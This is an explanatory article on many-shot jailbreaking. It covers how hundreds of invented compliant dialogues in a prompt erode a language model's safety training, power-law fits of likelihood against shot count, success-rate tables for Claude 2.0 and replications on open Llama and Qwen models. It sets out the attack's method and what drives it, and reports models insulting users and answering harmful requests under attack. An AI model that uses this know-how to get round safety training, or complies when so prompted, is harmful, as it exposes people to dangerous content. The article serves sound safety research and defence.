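# Power laws in many-shot in-context learning and many-shot jailbreaking

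## What are many-shot learning and many-shot jailbreaking?

Many-shot learning is the use of hundreds or thousands of worked examples in a language model's prompt to improve its answer to a new question of the same kind. Many-shot jailbreaking uses the same effect to get around a model's safety training. The prompt shows an AI assistant complying, tens to hundreds of times, with requests that the developer trained the model to refuse. With enough of these examples, the model is likely to comply with another such request. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publicly disclosed the attack in *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024). It reported that harmless learning and the jailbreak both grow with the number of examples according to a power law. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024), a paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, gave the full measurements later that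 year.

### Tokens, shots and in-context learning

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short words, fragments of longer words and punctuation marks. It assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To produce an answer, the model starts from a text called the prompt, picks a next token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once. Anthropic's help page *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, or about 400 tokens per page.

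Suppose a prompt consists of the English word "apple" followed by an arrow. A model could continue it with a definition, a colour or many other things. If the lines "bread → pain", "milk → lait" and "salt → sel" come first, the French word "pomme" becomes by far the most likely continuation, even though the prompt contains no instruction to translate. Each of the three pairs is a shot, a worked example (a question with its answer) that comes before the final question in the prompt. In-context learning is the process by which a model picks up a task or behaviour from such examples. It doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so the model doesn't retain what it picked up when it gets a new prompt without the examples.

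Textbooks such as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) classify prompts by how many examples, or shots, they contain. A zero-shot prompt has an instruction but no examples, a one-shot prompt has one example, and a few-shot prompt has several. These terms became common with GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020). GPT-3's context window of 2,048 tokens typically fitted 10 to 100 examples. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the model answered 64.3% correctly from an instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% in the few-shot setting. The usual alternative at the time was fine-tuning, which, unlike prompting, changes the model's weights and typically required thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for each task.

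"Learning" may be too strong a word. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether a model acquires a new task from the examples or merely recognises one from its training. Recognition is the more natural reading of the "pomme" example, because a model trained on a lot of French has already learned the word, and the three pairs only indicate that the answer should be in French. The same doubt applies to the jailbreak, since a model may have already absorbed harmful material in training.

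For several years, the context window kept the number of shots low, and researchers focused on choosing the few best ones. In experiments on 18 datasets, *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024) found that the difficulty had moved from selecting examples to collecting enough of them, because some datasets did not hold enough to fill the window. Prompting a model with this many examples is called many-shot learning, and it involves no hostile intent. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024) reports that performance kept improving past 2,000 examples and sometimes overtook fine-tuning on the same data.

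### Measuring an answer by its likelihood

Accuracy is a coarse measure of the effect of each extra shot. If the correct answer rises from the fifth most likely continuation to the second, accuracy may not change. Researchers therefore look at the probability the model assigns to a particular answer, usually reported as a negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. A lower NLL means the answer is more likely, and an NLL of zero means it has a probability of 1.

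| Probability of the answer | NLL |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 10% | 2.3 |
| 1% | 4.6 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 |

With invented numbers, the model in the word-pair example might give "pomme" a probability of 1% (an NLL of 4.6) without any pairs. One pair might raise the probability to 10% (an NLL of 2.3), and a few more might raise it to 50% (an NLL of 0.69). Halving the NLL always takes the square root of the probability, so going from 4.6 to 2.3 multiplies the probability by ten, but halving the NLL again to 1.15 only raises the probability from 10% to about 32%.

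For a prompt with n shots, where q stands for a question and a for its answer, the quantity is

NLL = −ln P(a\* | q₁, a₁, …, qₙ, aₙ, q\*)

Here q\* is the final question, a\* is the answer whose likelihood the researcher measures, and the vertical bar means "given everything that follows". A single prompt gives a noisy estimate, so Anil and colleagues average over many final questions and random draws of the shots. In most of their experiments, the final question comes from the same collection as the shots, as "apple" does with "bread" and "milk".

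The probability of a long answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so the answer's NLL is the sum of the tokens' NLLs. An answer of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 60%, has an NLL of about 102. The chance of drawing exactly those 200 tokens is practically nil, but the model may still be quite likely to give an equivalent answer in other words. An NLL in the hundreds therefore doesn't show that the model is safe. The useful measurement is how the NLL changes as the number of shots increases.

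Negative log-likelihood (NLL) can show that an attack is becoming more effective while successes are still too rare to count, which is why Anil and colleagues chose log-probabilities. Suppose the chance of a short harmful answer rises from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000. A researcher who samples a hundred responses will most likely see no harmful answer either time, but the NLL falls from 11.5 to 9.2.

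### What safety training does, and what the attack does to it

A model trained only to continue text will continue harmful text as readily as any other text. Developers then train it further to act as an assistant and refuse harmful requests. In supervised fine-tuning, they adjust its weights using sample dialogues that contain good answers, including refusals. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a scoring system rates them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Harmful answers score badly, so they become rarer.

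A jailbreak is any method of getting around these safeguards. In many-shot jailbreaking, someone writes a long series of invented exchanges in which an assistant does what the real model would refuse to do, adds the real request at the end, and submits everything as one prompt. The invented answers are shots, and they influence the next answer just as "bread → pain" influences the translation of "apple". The model doesn't have to treat them as its own earlier answers for this to work. The behaviour in the examples can be fairly mild (one of the tests by Anil and colleagues is whether the assistant starts insulting people who ask it harmless questions) or seriously dangerous.

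Safety training makes the model more likely to refuse, while the examples in the prompt make it more likely to comply. Safety training ends before the prompt arrives, but an attacker can keep adding shots until the context window is full. To measure the attack, researchers compute the same NLL as before, with a harmful answer in place of a\*. If the NLL falls as shots are added, the model is becoming more likely to give the harmful answer.

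### From few shots to many

*Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (Rao, Vashistha and colleagues, 2023) already classified "few-shot hacking" as a type of jailbreak. The term covers prompts whose examples carry misleading labels so that the model mistakes the task, which is a wider category than getting it to drop a refusal. *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023), the direct predecessor of many-shot jailbreaking, followed a few months later. It tested prompts with between 1 and 20 shots, each showing an assistant complying with a harmful request. The attack's success rate against OpenAI's GPT-4, on a standard collection of about 500 harmful requests, was 0% with one shot, 46% with ten and 81% with twenty.

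Context length also limited the experiment by Wei and colleagues. Three of the models they attacked had windows of 4,096 tokens. Two of these had room for 15 shots, but Llama 2 had room for only 10 because of its long system prompt. In every model with room for more than 10 shots, the success rate was still rising slowly at the largest number they tried.

Anil and colleagues describe context windows growing from about 4,000 tokens to 10 million over the course of 2023, though they cite a 2024 report for the upper figure. Generally available models took longer to reach that size. In a table by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, the first model with a 10-million-token window is Meta's Llama 4 Scout, from April 2025.

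A longer context window lets the attack include more invented exchanges. Anthropic tested up to 256 in a prompt, and the longest prompts of Anil and colleagues ran to nearly 70,000 tokens. If those were the prompts with 256 exchanges, each exchange took about 270 tokens. A window of 4,096 tokens holds 15 exchanges of that length, the same number at which Wei and colleagues had to stop.

| Model | Date | Context window (tokens) | Exchanges of 270 tokens that would fit | Source for the window |
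|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 2,048 | 7 | Brown and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | June 2023 | 4,000 | 14 | Epoch AI |
| Claude 2 | July 2023 | 100,000 | 370 | Epoch AI |
| Claude 2.1 | November 2023 | 200,000 | 740 | Epoch AI |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | May 2024 | 2,000,000 | 7,400 | Epoch AI |

A prompt with hundreds of full-length exchanges was therefore impossible on most models in early 2023 but possible on Claude 2 by that summer. Anthropic reports that prompts with only a handful of exchanges were still refused, and Anil and colleagues judge ordinary safety training sufficient against the short version of the attack. The 81% on GPT-4 with twenty shots fits poorly with that judgement and shows that short prompts were not harmless. Models evidently differ in how many shots they withstand, and no fixed number separates "few" from "many". The longer window let attackers add more shots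 when shorter prompts had failed.

Anthropic publicly disclosed the attack on 2 April 2024, after briefing other developers in confidence and putting some countermeasures in place on its own systems. It said that others would probably find the attack soon, because it was simple and short versions were already in print. It also said that wider knowledge would speed up a remedy, and that it was better to work on the problem while models were, in its view, not yet capable of truly catastrophic harm.

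Windows of about a million tokens are now ordinary among leading models. The documentation for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, released in September 2026, gives a window of 1,050,000 tokens, roughly 500 times that of GPT-3, of which the prompt may take up 922,000. Anthropic lists one million tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 in its chat product. Epoch AI estimated that the longest windows grew about 30-fold a year from mid-2023, but its table already shows a million tokens for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in April 2025, so OpenAI's flagship window has barely changed since then. A prompt of 922,000 tokens has room for more than 3,000 exchanges of the length above, over ten times as many as Anthropic tried in 2024.

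The first question is whether the curve is a power law, in which the NLL (apart from any floor it cannot fall below) shrinks by the same factor each time the number of shots doubles. If it is, the 2024 measurements can be used to forecast the effect of longer prompts. The second question is whether model size changes the curve. If larger models learn faster from examples, the most capable systems may also be the easiest to jailbreak. The third is whether safety training changes the rate at which the NLL falls or only its starting value. If the NLL starts higher, an attacker needs a longer prompt, but if it doesn't fall as shots are added, the attack would fail at any length.

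## What exactly follows a power law?

The power law describes the average negative log-likelihood (NLL) of harmful answers that researchers prepared in advance. It doesn't describe the attack success rate, which is the share of a model's own responses that a judge classes as harmful. Anil and colleagues fitted the average NLL after n shots with the formula

NLL(n) = C·n^(−α) + K

where C, α and K are constants that depend on the model and the task.

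### The three parameters

K is the floor that the NLL approaches as the number of shots grows. C is the curve's height above that floor at one shot, because n^(−α) equals 1 when n is 1. The exponent α determines how quickly the distance to the floor shrinks. Doubling the number of shots multiplies that distance by 2^(−α), so it halves when α = 1 and shrinks by about 29% when α = 0.5.

Doubling the number of shots shrinks the distance to the floor by the same factor wherever the doubling starts. Going from 100 shots to 200 has the same proportional effect as going from one to two, but takes 100 extra shots instead of one. Under exponential decay, each additional shot would remove the same fraction of the remaining distance, and the curve would get close to its floor much sooner.

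Researchers usually draw these curves on a log-log plot, where equal distances along either axis stand for equal ratios. The step from 1 to 2 shots is as wide as the step from 64 to 128. If K is zero, taking the logarithm of both sides of the formula gives

ln NLL = ln C − α·ln n

which is a straight line with slope −α and height ln C at one shot. If K is positive, the line bends and levels off. Its slope at any point is −α times the fraction of the NLL that lies above the floor. Take the invented values C = 5, α = 0.5 and K = 0.5. At one shot, 5 of the 5.5 units lie above the floor, so the slope is about −0.45. At 100 shots, half of the NLL lies above the floor and the slope is −0.25. At 10,000 shots it is about −0.05, and the curve is almost flat. A plot that stops at 30 shots could easily pass for a straight line.

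The formula has no value at zero shots, because n^(−α) grows without limit as n approaches zero. Strictly, the intercept gives the value at one shot, though Anil and colleagues describe it as a measure of the zero-shot likelihood. They also tried a "bounded" version, which adds a fourth parameter and stays finite at zero.

### How many shots an attack needs

Suppose an attack counts as successful once the NLL has fallen to some target L. Setting C·n^(−α) + K equal to L and solving for n gives

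n = (C / (L − K))^(1/α)

The table below uses invented numbers and a target of L = 0.7, which corresponds to a probability of about 50% for a one-word answer. The last column assumes 270 tokens per exchange, roughly their length in the 2024 experiments.

| Case | C | α | K | Shots needed | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 51 | 14,000 |
| C doubled | 10 | 0.5 | 0 | 204 | 55,000 |
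| α halved | 5 | 0.25 | 0 | about 2,600 | 700,000 |
| Floor at 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 625 | 170,000 |
| Floor at 0.7 or higher | 5 | 0.5 | ≥ 0.7 | no number suffices | – |
| α at zero | 5 | 0 | 0 | no number suffices | – |

Doubling C multiplies the number of shots by 2^(1/α), which is four when α is 0.5. Halving α squares the number of shots, which is a much larger increase. But both changes only delay the attack, and 700,000 tokens would fit into the largest context windows now on sale. The attack fails at every length only if α falls to zero, so extra shots have no effect, or if K rises to the target or above it. Anil and colleagues therefore conclude that an effective defence has to reduce the slope or raise K.

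Anil and colleagues note that a unit increase in the intercept exponentially increases the number of shots needed, and that this delay might still be enough to protect a model with a limited context window. This is true of the intercept on a log-log plot, ln C, but not of C itself. The size of the increase depends heavily on the exponent α. Adding 1 to ln C multiplies the number of shots needed by e^(1/α), which is about 7 when α is 0.5 and about 22,000 when α is 0.1.

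Anil and colleagues are inconsistent about whether safety training raises or lowers the intercept. In the main text, they write that training mainly increases it. In the caption of the figure that presents this result, they write that training decreases it, and in the caption of the next figure, that training increases it. The error was already in the version they released in April 2024. All of these passages describe training as making a harmful answer less likely when the prompt contains no examples. A less likely answer has a higher NLL, so "increases" is correct, and a higher intercept means that an attacker needs more shots.

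### Likelihood and success rate

With few shots, successes are too rare for the success rate to show progress. In Anil and colleagues' table of results for harmful requests, for example, the smallest success rate above zero is 0.39%, or one response in 256, and violent or hateful requests still succeeded at most once at 16 shots.

The same problem occurs at the other end of the scale. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) tracked both measures as Falcon, a family of openly available models, learned from examples to label the sentiment of film reviews. Accuracy soon levelled off, but the probability of the correct label kept rising with more examples.

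NLL also takes little compute to measure. As a model reads a prompt with 100 shots, it assigns a probability to every token given the text before it, including the tokens of the 100 answers. One pass yields a measurement for each number of preceding shots, and the model doesn't have to generate anything. Anil and colleagues used this method and arranged their prompts so that the measurements at different shot counts relied largely on the same answers. This reduces noise but adds some bias. It also means that neighbouring points on a curve aren't independent, so a smooth curve is weaker evidence for the formula than it looks.

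Even for a single one-word answer, the probability doesn't follow a power law when the NLL does. The curve below uses the starting values from the table above (C = 5, α = 0.5, K = 0).

| Shots | NLL | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 0.7% |
| 4 | 2.5 | 8% |
| 16 | 1.25 | 29% |
| 64 | 0.63 | 54% |
| 256 | 0.31 | 73% |
| 1,024 | 0.16 | 86% |

The NLL halves in every row, but the probability rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. The right-hand column alone could suggest that the model learned suddenly, somewhere between 4 and 64 shots. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), which treats in-context learning as belief updating, also starts from a power law for log-probabilities and predicts an S-shaped curve for behaviour.

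The choice of measure can also affect which formula seems to fit best. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) compares the power law with other formulas by their errors on raw probabilities. Predicting 1% when the true probability is 0.1% is an error of only 0.9 percentage points on that scale, but it is an error of 2.3 in NLL, as large as predicting 100% when the true probability is 10%.

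Averaging over many questions separates the two measures further, because the average of the logarithms isn't the logarithm of the average. For example, if the model gives the harmful answer to one question with a probability of 50% and to another with a probability of 0.01%, the average success rate is 25%. The average NLL is 4.95, which corresponds to a probability of only 0.7%.

If extra shots raise the smaller probability from 0.01% to 1%, the average NLL drops from 4.95 to 2.65, but the success rate rises only from 25% to 25.5%. If they instead raise the larger probability from 50% to 90%, the success rate rises to 45%, but the average NLL falls only to 4.66. The average NLL is sensitive mostly to the questions on which the model rarely complies, while the success rate is sensitive mostly to those on which it already often does. Calculating one from the other therefore requires knowing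 how the probabilities are spread across the questions.

Another power law in jailbreaking research is easy to confuse with this one. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) studies repeated attempts at the same request, with no shots involved. Earlier researchers had found that the negative logarithm of the average success rate falls as a power law in the number of attempts, k. For any single request, however, the negative logarithm of the success rate should fall exponentially once k is large, because at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the probability that one attempt succeeds.

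Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed the exponential fall on each of 159 harmful requests and 128 mathematics problems. The power law appeared only in the average, because a few cases with a tiny p needed a very large number of attempts. One model, Llama 3 8B, complied with every request within the permitted number of attempts, and its average fell faster than any power law. The result doesn't apply directly to shots, but it shows that an average over questions can follow a curve that no individual question follows.

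### What the NLL of a long answer measures

Anil and colleagues write the left side of their formula as the log-probability of a harmful response, but they measured the log-probability of the exact wording of a particular harmful response. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) more cautiously call this a proxy for the probability that the model responds inappropriately.

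The proxy works well on yes/no questions. In one test, the model must say whether it agrees with statements typical of a psychopath, so there is essentially one way to give the harmful answer. The NLLs on that test range from about 10, a chance of one in 22,000, down to about 0.0001, or near certainty.

For longer answers, where the NLL is a sum over all the tokens, the plots by Anil and colleagues show values between roughly 100 and 160 for insults, and between 240 and 570 for answers to harmful requests. Most of that has little to do with willingness to comply. Because the prepared answer a\* is itself a compliant answer, its probability splits exactly into two factors, and its NLL into two terms:

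NLL = −ln P(comply) − ln P(a\* | comply)

The first term measures how likely the model is to comply, and the second measures how well it predicts the exact wording of the answer when it does. Suppose a model complies once in a thousand times, and the prepared answer has 200 tokens, each with a probability of 60% once the model is complying. The first term is then 6.9 and the second is 102. If adding shots makes the model comply every time and changes nothing else, the success rate rises from 0.1% to 100%, but the NLL falls only from 109 to 102, or about 6%.

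The two terms can also move together. A single model wrote all the insulting answers in the experiment, so they presumably share a style, and each additional shot gives the attacked model another sample of it. On about the scale of the insult plots, a curve might fall from 140 to 120 as the number of shots grows sixteenfold, which makes the exact answer nearly 500 million times more likely. If willingness alone explained this, the model would have had to start out complying at most about once in 500 million times. A large part of the fall much more plausibly comes from better guesses about wording, length and tone. A power law in these sums is therefore good evidence that the model is learning from the examples, but weaker evidence about its willingness to comply.

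The wording term also distorts the exponent. If K is zero, a fall from 140 to 120 over sixteen times as many shots gives

α = ln(140/120) / ln 16 ≈ 0.06

But a floor of zero would mean that, with enough shots, the model predicts every word of a long insult with certainty, which is hardly possible. If the floor is 100, the distance above it falls from 40 to 20, and the same two points give α = 0.25. If the floor is 110, they give about 0.4. Exponents are therefore comparable only when the researchers treated the floor the same way, and a shallow line for long answers doesn't by itself show that the model resists the attack.

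For the same reason, a high floor protects a model only if it comes from a low probability of complying, rather than from the many ways to word a long answer.

Dividing the sum by the number of tokens makes answers of different lengths easier to compare. Ackerman and Panickssery do this in their experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. The division doesn't remove the wording term, though. If all the answers are equally long, it shrinks C and K by the same factor and leaves α unchanged. On one set of harmful requests, in a test that kept the model's real role markers out of the attack text, they report a slope of −0.022, which appears from the other figures in their table to be the change per doubling of the number of shots. If K is zero, that corresponds to an α between 0.02 and 0.07, depending on the base of their logarithms, which is about the same as in the insult example.

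For long answers, researchers have to find the target L in the shots-needed formula by comparing NLLs with the model's actual responses, rather than deriving it from a probability of 50%. On that same set of requests, Ackerman and Panickssery estimated that jailbreaks begin at an average NLL of about 1.0 per token, or a total of 200 for a 200-token answer. They then extended the line for a version of the model they had trained to resist the attack, and found that it would reach 1.0 at around 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens, four times the model's context window. Their longest prompts had 48 shots, so the forecast holds only if the line stays straight to more than five times that number.

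## How does the attack's success grow with the number of shots?

Anil and colleagues also had models write their own responses and counted the harmful ones, because the NLL of a prepared answer doesn't measure how often a model complies. Against Anthropic's Claude 2.0, requests for deceptive content succeeded 0.39% of the time with four shots and 72.66% with 205.

### How Anil and colleagues tested the attack

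They ran three kinds of test.

| Test | Final questions | Harmful behaviour | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy-violating requests | About 10,000 requests in four categories | Answering instead of refusing | Claude 2.0 |
| Personality questions | Yes/no questions, 2,000 per trait | Answering as someone with a malign trait would | Five models for psychopathy, Claude 2.0 for four other traits |
| Insults | 568 harmless questions | Insulting the user | Claude 2.0 |

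A "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic had trained to follow instructions but not to refuse, wrote the policy-violating requests, the answers to them and the insults. The researchers checked 200 requests from each category by hand. People had written the 568 harmless questions earlier, for ordinary training.

The five models, all from 2023, were Claude 2.0, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and Mistral's small open model Mistral 7B. Google's models are missing because they didn't provide the probabilities needed to calculate an NLL.

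The researchers gave Claude 2.0 about a dozen hand-labelled examples and had it sort responses to policy-violating requests into refusals and potentially harmful answers. It classified about 98% of 2,000 hand-labelled cases correctly. Under this method, an attack counts as a success if the attacked model doesn't refuse, whether or not its answer is accurate or would help anyone do harm.

Each trial began with a prompt of the maximum length. The researchers made the shorter versions by cutting examples from the beginning, so the final question was the same at every length. Easier final questions in the longer prompts therefore can't explain a rise in the success rate. The longest prompts had nearly 70,000 tokens. If they held 205 exchanges, the largest number in the results table, each exchange averaged about 340 tokens, compared with about 270 if they held 256.

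The basic attack also requires API access. Chat products such as ChatGPT and Claude.ai didn't let users insert an invented dialogue history.

### Success rates on policy-violating requests

Anil and colleagues give these success rates for Claude 2.0:

| Shots | Deception | Illegal or regulated goods | Discrimination | Violent or hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39% | 0% | 0.78% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.39% | 0% | 0.39% | 0% |
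| 8 | 1.17% | 0% | 0.78% | 0.39% |
| 16 | 5.86% | 0.39% | 1.95% | 0% |
| 32 | 18.36% | 11.72% | 8.20% | 3.91% |
| 64 | 36.72% | 31.25% | 33.20% | 13.67% |
| 128 | 51.17% | 39.84% | 64.45% | 28.91% |
| 205 | 72.66% | 57.42% | 67.58% | 39.06% |

The attack almost never succeeds with eight or fewer shots. Most of the increase in its success rate comes between 16 and 128 shots. At 205 shots, it succeeds 39% to 68% of the time in every category except deception, where the rate is higher. Violent or hateful requests need about three times as many shots as deceptive ones to reach a similar rate (39% at 205 shots, compared with 37% at 64 shots).

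Every rate in the table is a multiple of 1/256, so each presumably comes from 256 prompts, although the description of the data mentions 512 items per category. With 256 prompts, a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about six percentage points. Anil and colleagues report no plateau in the harmful response rate. The lack of a plateau is clear for three categories, but the rate for discrimination rose by only three points between 128 and 205 shots, well within the margin of error.

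The judge's errors matter most at the top of the table, where successes are few. An error rate of 2% would produce about five wrong verdicts in 256, more than the total number of successes in any category at eight shots or fewer. The zeros suggest that the judge rarely mistook a plain refusal for a harmful answer, but the lone successes could still be mistakes.

### Is the success rate itself a power law?

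If the success rate behaved like an NLL with a floor of zero, minus its natural logarithm would fall along a straight line on a log-log plot, and the slope would be the same at every step. For deception, the calculation gives:

| Shots | Success rate | −ln(success rate) | Steepness since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.39% | 5.55 | – |
| 8 | 1.17% | 4.45 | 0.32 |
| 16 | 5.86% | 2.84 | 0.65 |
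| 32 | 18.36% | 1.70 | 0.74 |
| 64 | 36.72% | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 128 | 51.17% | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| 205 | 72.66% | 0.32 | 1.57 |

The steepness of the success curve stays roughly constant between 16 and 64 shots, dips, and then more than doubles. A line fitted to the rates from 16 to 128 shots would have predicted a success rate of about 62% at 205 shots, ten percentage points too low.

The other categories bend in different places:

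| Step | Deception | Illegal or regulated goods | Discrimination | Violent or hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 to 64 shots | 0.76 | 0.88 | 1.18 | 0.70 |
| 64 to 128 shots | 0.58 | 0.34 | 1.33 | 0.68 |
| 128 to 205 shots | 1.57 | 1.07 | 0.24 | 0.59 |

The success rates don't form a clean power law. The curve for deception gets steeper at the end, while the one for discrimination almost levels off. Much of this unevenness is probably noise. A real departure from the power law, such as a threshold above which the attack suddenly starts working, would be more likely to appear at the same number of shots in several categories. If each rate comes from a separate sample of 256 prompts, the 95% range for the steepness of deception's last step is about 0.9 to 2.2, and the range for the step before it is about 0.2 to 0.9. The rates are too noisy to rule out a power law. For deception, a single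 line with a steepness of about 0.8 would pass within two standard errors of every rate from 16 shots onwards.

They do show that the exponent of the NLL can't stand in for the growth of the success rate. In the plot of NLLs for the same four categories, all the curves lie between about 400 and 560 from one shot to 64. Even a curve that fell all the way from the top of that range to the bottom would have an average steepness of only

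ln(560/400) / ln 64 ≈ 0.08

which is about a tenth of the steepness of the success rates, because most of the NLL of a long answer reflects its wording. Anyone who forecast the success rate from an exponent of 0.08 would expect almost no progress between 16 and 205 shots, when in fact the deception rate rose from 6% to 73%.

### Personality questions and insults

Claude 2.0 gave the malign answer almost every time on the personality questions about narcissism, Machiavellianism, the belief that the ends justify the means, and the wish to acquire resources once the prompt contained more than 128 shots. On the psychopathy questions, all five models gave the malign answer nearly 100% of the time with enough shots, and their NLLs eventually followed straight lines on a log-log plot.

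These questions are short, so a hundred of them use far fewer tokens than a hundred detailed answers to harmful requests. Llama 2 reached nearly complete adoption even though its context window holds only 4,096 tokens. The effect therefore doesn't require a very long prompt, at least when the behaviour is as mild as agreeing with an unpleasant statement.

Insults took even fewer shots. Claude 2.0 insulted the user more than half of the time after about eight examples and more than 90% of the time after 256. With eight examples, the same model still refused nearly every policy-violating request, so safety training evidently protects against some behaviours much better than others. A claim that the attack "works at 100 shots" is therefore hard to interpret unless it names the test.

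### The HarmBench test

A separate part of the same team also tried the attack on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests with a standard way to score responses. They wrote their own code and made some different design choices. Against Claude 2.0, the attack with 128 shots succeeded 31% of the time on 200 requests. The best result HarmBench had previously listed for this model was 2%, from an automated attack called PAIR.

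The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the team used GPT-4 as the judge instead of HarmBench's classifier. The two agreed on 91% of 200,000 earlier responses. Where they disagreed, GPT-4 usually labeled the response harmless, so using it probably didn't inflate the 31%.

That figure is lower than the 46% average for the four categories of policy-violating requests at 128 shots, but the requests and judges differ. The HarmBench examples were spread unevenly over the types of harm, and the types with the fewest examples in the prompts had the lowest success rates. Anil and colleagues warn against reading those low rates as a sign of robustness.

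HarmBench makes the result easier to compare with other attacks, and the separate code makes a programming error less likely. But the testers belonged to the team that had discovered the attack, so this isn't an outside replication. The main experiments are also hard for outsiders to repeat exactly, because the models, code and data are largely proprietary. Anil and colleagues published no error bars, arguing that measuring trends across many datasets was a better use of their computing budget than getting precise figures on one. This defence is reasonable for the claim that more shots help the attack, which every test supports, but weaker for claims about exponents, where a small change in slope matters a great deal.

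### What moves the curve

Anil and colleagues varied the format of the invented dialogue in the insult test, for example by changing the speaker labels. This shifted the intercept of the NLL curve but barely changed its slope. As the dialogue went on, the model's internal representation of unfamiliar labels became more like that of the normal user and assistant labels, so the model apparently learns the format from the prompt along with the behaviour.

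Ackerman and Panickssery found the same thing for insults on Llama 3.1 8B, where the slope stayed at −0.013 when they replaced the model's real role markers with invented ones. But the slope became significantly flatter on three sets of harmful requests. They suspect that a model this small partly fails to parse the unfamiliar markers, in which case a larger model might behave more like Claude 2.0. Another possible explanation is that format affects harmful requests differently from insults, the only case for which Anil and colleagues report its effect.

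The attack's success also depends on the range of topics in the examples. When the final request concerned deception, examples drawn only from the discrimination category had no effect, but examples from every category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception. In most other categories, leaving out the target topic made the attack weaker, but its success still rose with the number of shots. This suggests that the examples must be varied for the model to learn something general, such as "this assistant complies", rather than only how to treat a single kind of request.

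Combining the attack with another jailbreak can lower the intercept, so that fewer shots are enough.

### Replications on open models

Ackerman and Panickssery ran the closest replication, on Llama 3.1 8B. They found that the NLL followed straight lines on a log-log plot. They also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo judge 100 responses for each test and prompt length. The table gives the share of inappropriate responses from the original model, before the researchers trained it to resist the attack. Ranges show where the two judges disagreed.

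| Test | No shots | 4 shots | Longest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, set 1 | 5–8% | 4–7% | 44–46% (48 shots) |
| Harmful requests, set 2 | 1% | 6–7% | 29% (48 shots) |
| Harmful requests, set 3 | 1–2% | 3% | 21–22% (28 shots) |
| Insults | 2% | 42% | 96–97% (48 shots) |

Much as with Claude 2.0, harmful requests rarely succeed after a few shots but often succeed after dozens, and insults become common after far fewer shots. Unlike Anthropic's main experiments, these use a model that anyone can download. They aren't fully independent of the original paper, because Panickssery co-wrote it and the insults came from its data.

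The results seem to conflict with *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report on the model family, which states that a targeted countermeasure effectively neutralised even attacks with 256 shots. Ackerman and Panickssery's attacks succeeded with no more than 48. Meta may have tested different requests, formats or model sizes, and may not have counted casual insults as violations. Still, the results on harmful requests show that the countermeasure, if Meta applied it to the 8B model, didn't work against every set of examples.

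In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) present the most serious challenge to the idea that more shots mean more success. They tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Alibaba's open Qwen 2.5 models with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. They used 50 clearly harmful requests, shuffled the examples five times and had GPT-4o judge the responses.

In their main experiments, success peaked at around 500 to 1,000 tokens, then fell, and recovered only near the maximum length. They also filled the same 128,000 tokens with 128, 512 or 2,048 examples. The success rate depended mainly on the length of the prompt and much less on the number of examples. Examples from a wide range of topics had no consistent advantage over examples from one topic, contrary to what Anil and colleagues found.

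The original experiments leave open whether the number of shots or the length of the prompt raises the success rate, because the two rise together when all the examples are about equally long. If length is the cause, a law in terms of shots would be a by-product of how long each example is. The psychopathy questions are evidence against length as the whole explanation, since Llama 2 adopted the behaviour within 4,096 tokens.

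The experiments also used different prompts, which may explain much of the conflict. Kim and colleagues' main prompts began with an instruction that itself pushed the model to misbehave. The early peak may reflect that instruction, and the later fall its weakening influence as more text separated it from the final request. With an ordinary, safe instruction, the models mostly resisted until the success rate rose near the maximum length. That is closer to the curve for Claude 2.0, which also starts flat. Kim and colleagues suggest a reason for the disagreement about topics: they took their examples from public datasets, which the models may have seen before, while Anthropic generated new ones.

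In the Llama 3.1 8B base model, which had not been instruction-tuned, harmful examples raised the success rate but harmless ones didn't, as in-context learning would predict. The content of the examples mattered much less in the tuned models. In-context learning therefore explains the base model's results well, but long prompts also seem to weaken the refusals of some tuned models in another way.

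Ackerman and Panickssery give the context window of Llama 3.1 8B as 8,192 tokens, but Kim and colleagues ran models of the same family at 128,000. Researchers could therefore have tested the straight lines directly at several hundred shots on an open model. Such a test would need an ordinary instruction and examples of several lengths to separate the effect of the number of shots from that of length.

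### Tests on models of 2025 and 2026

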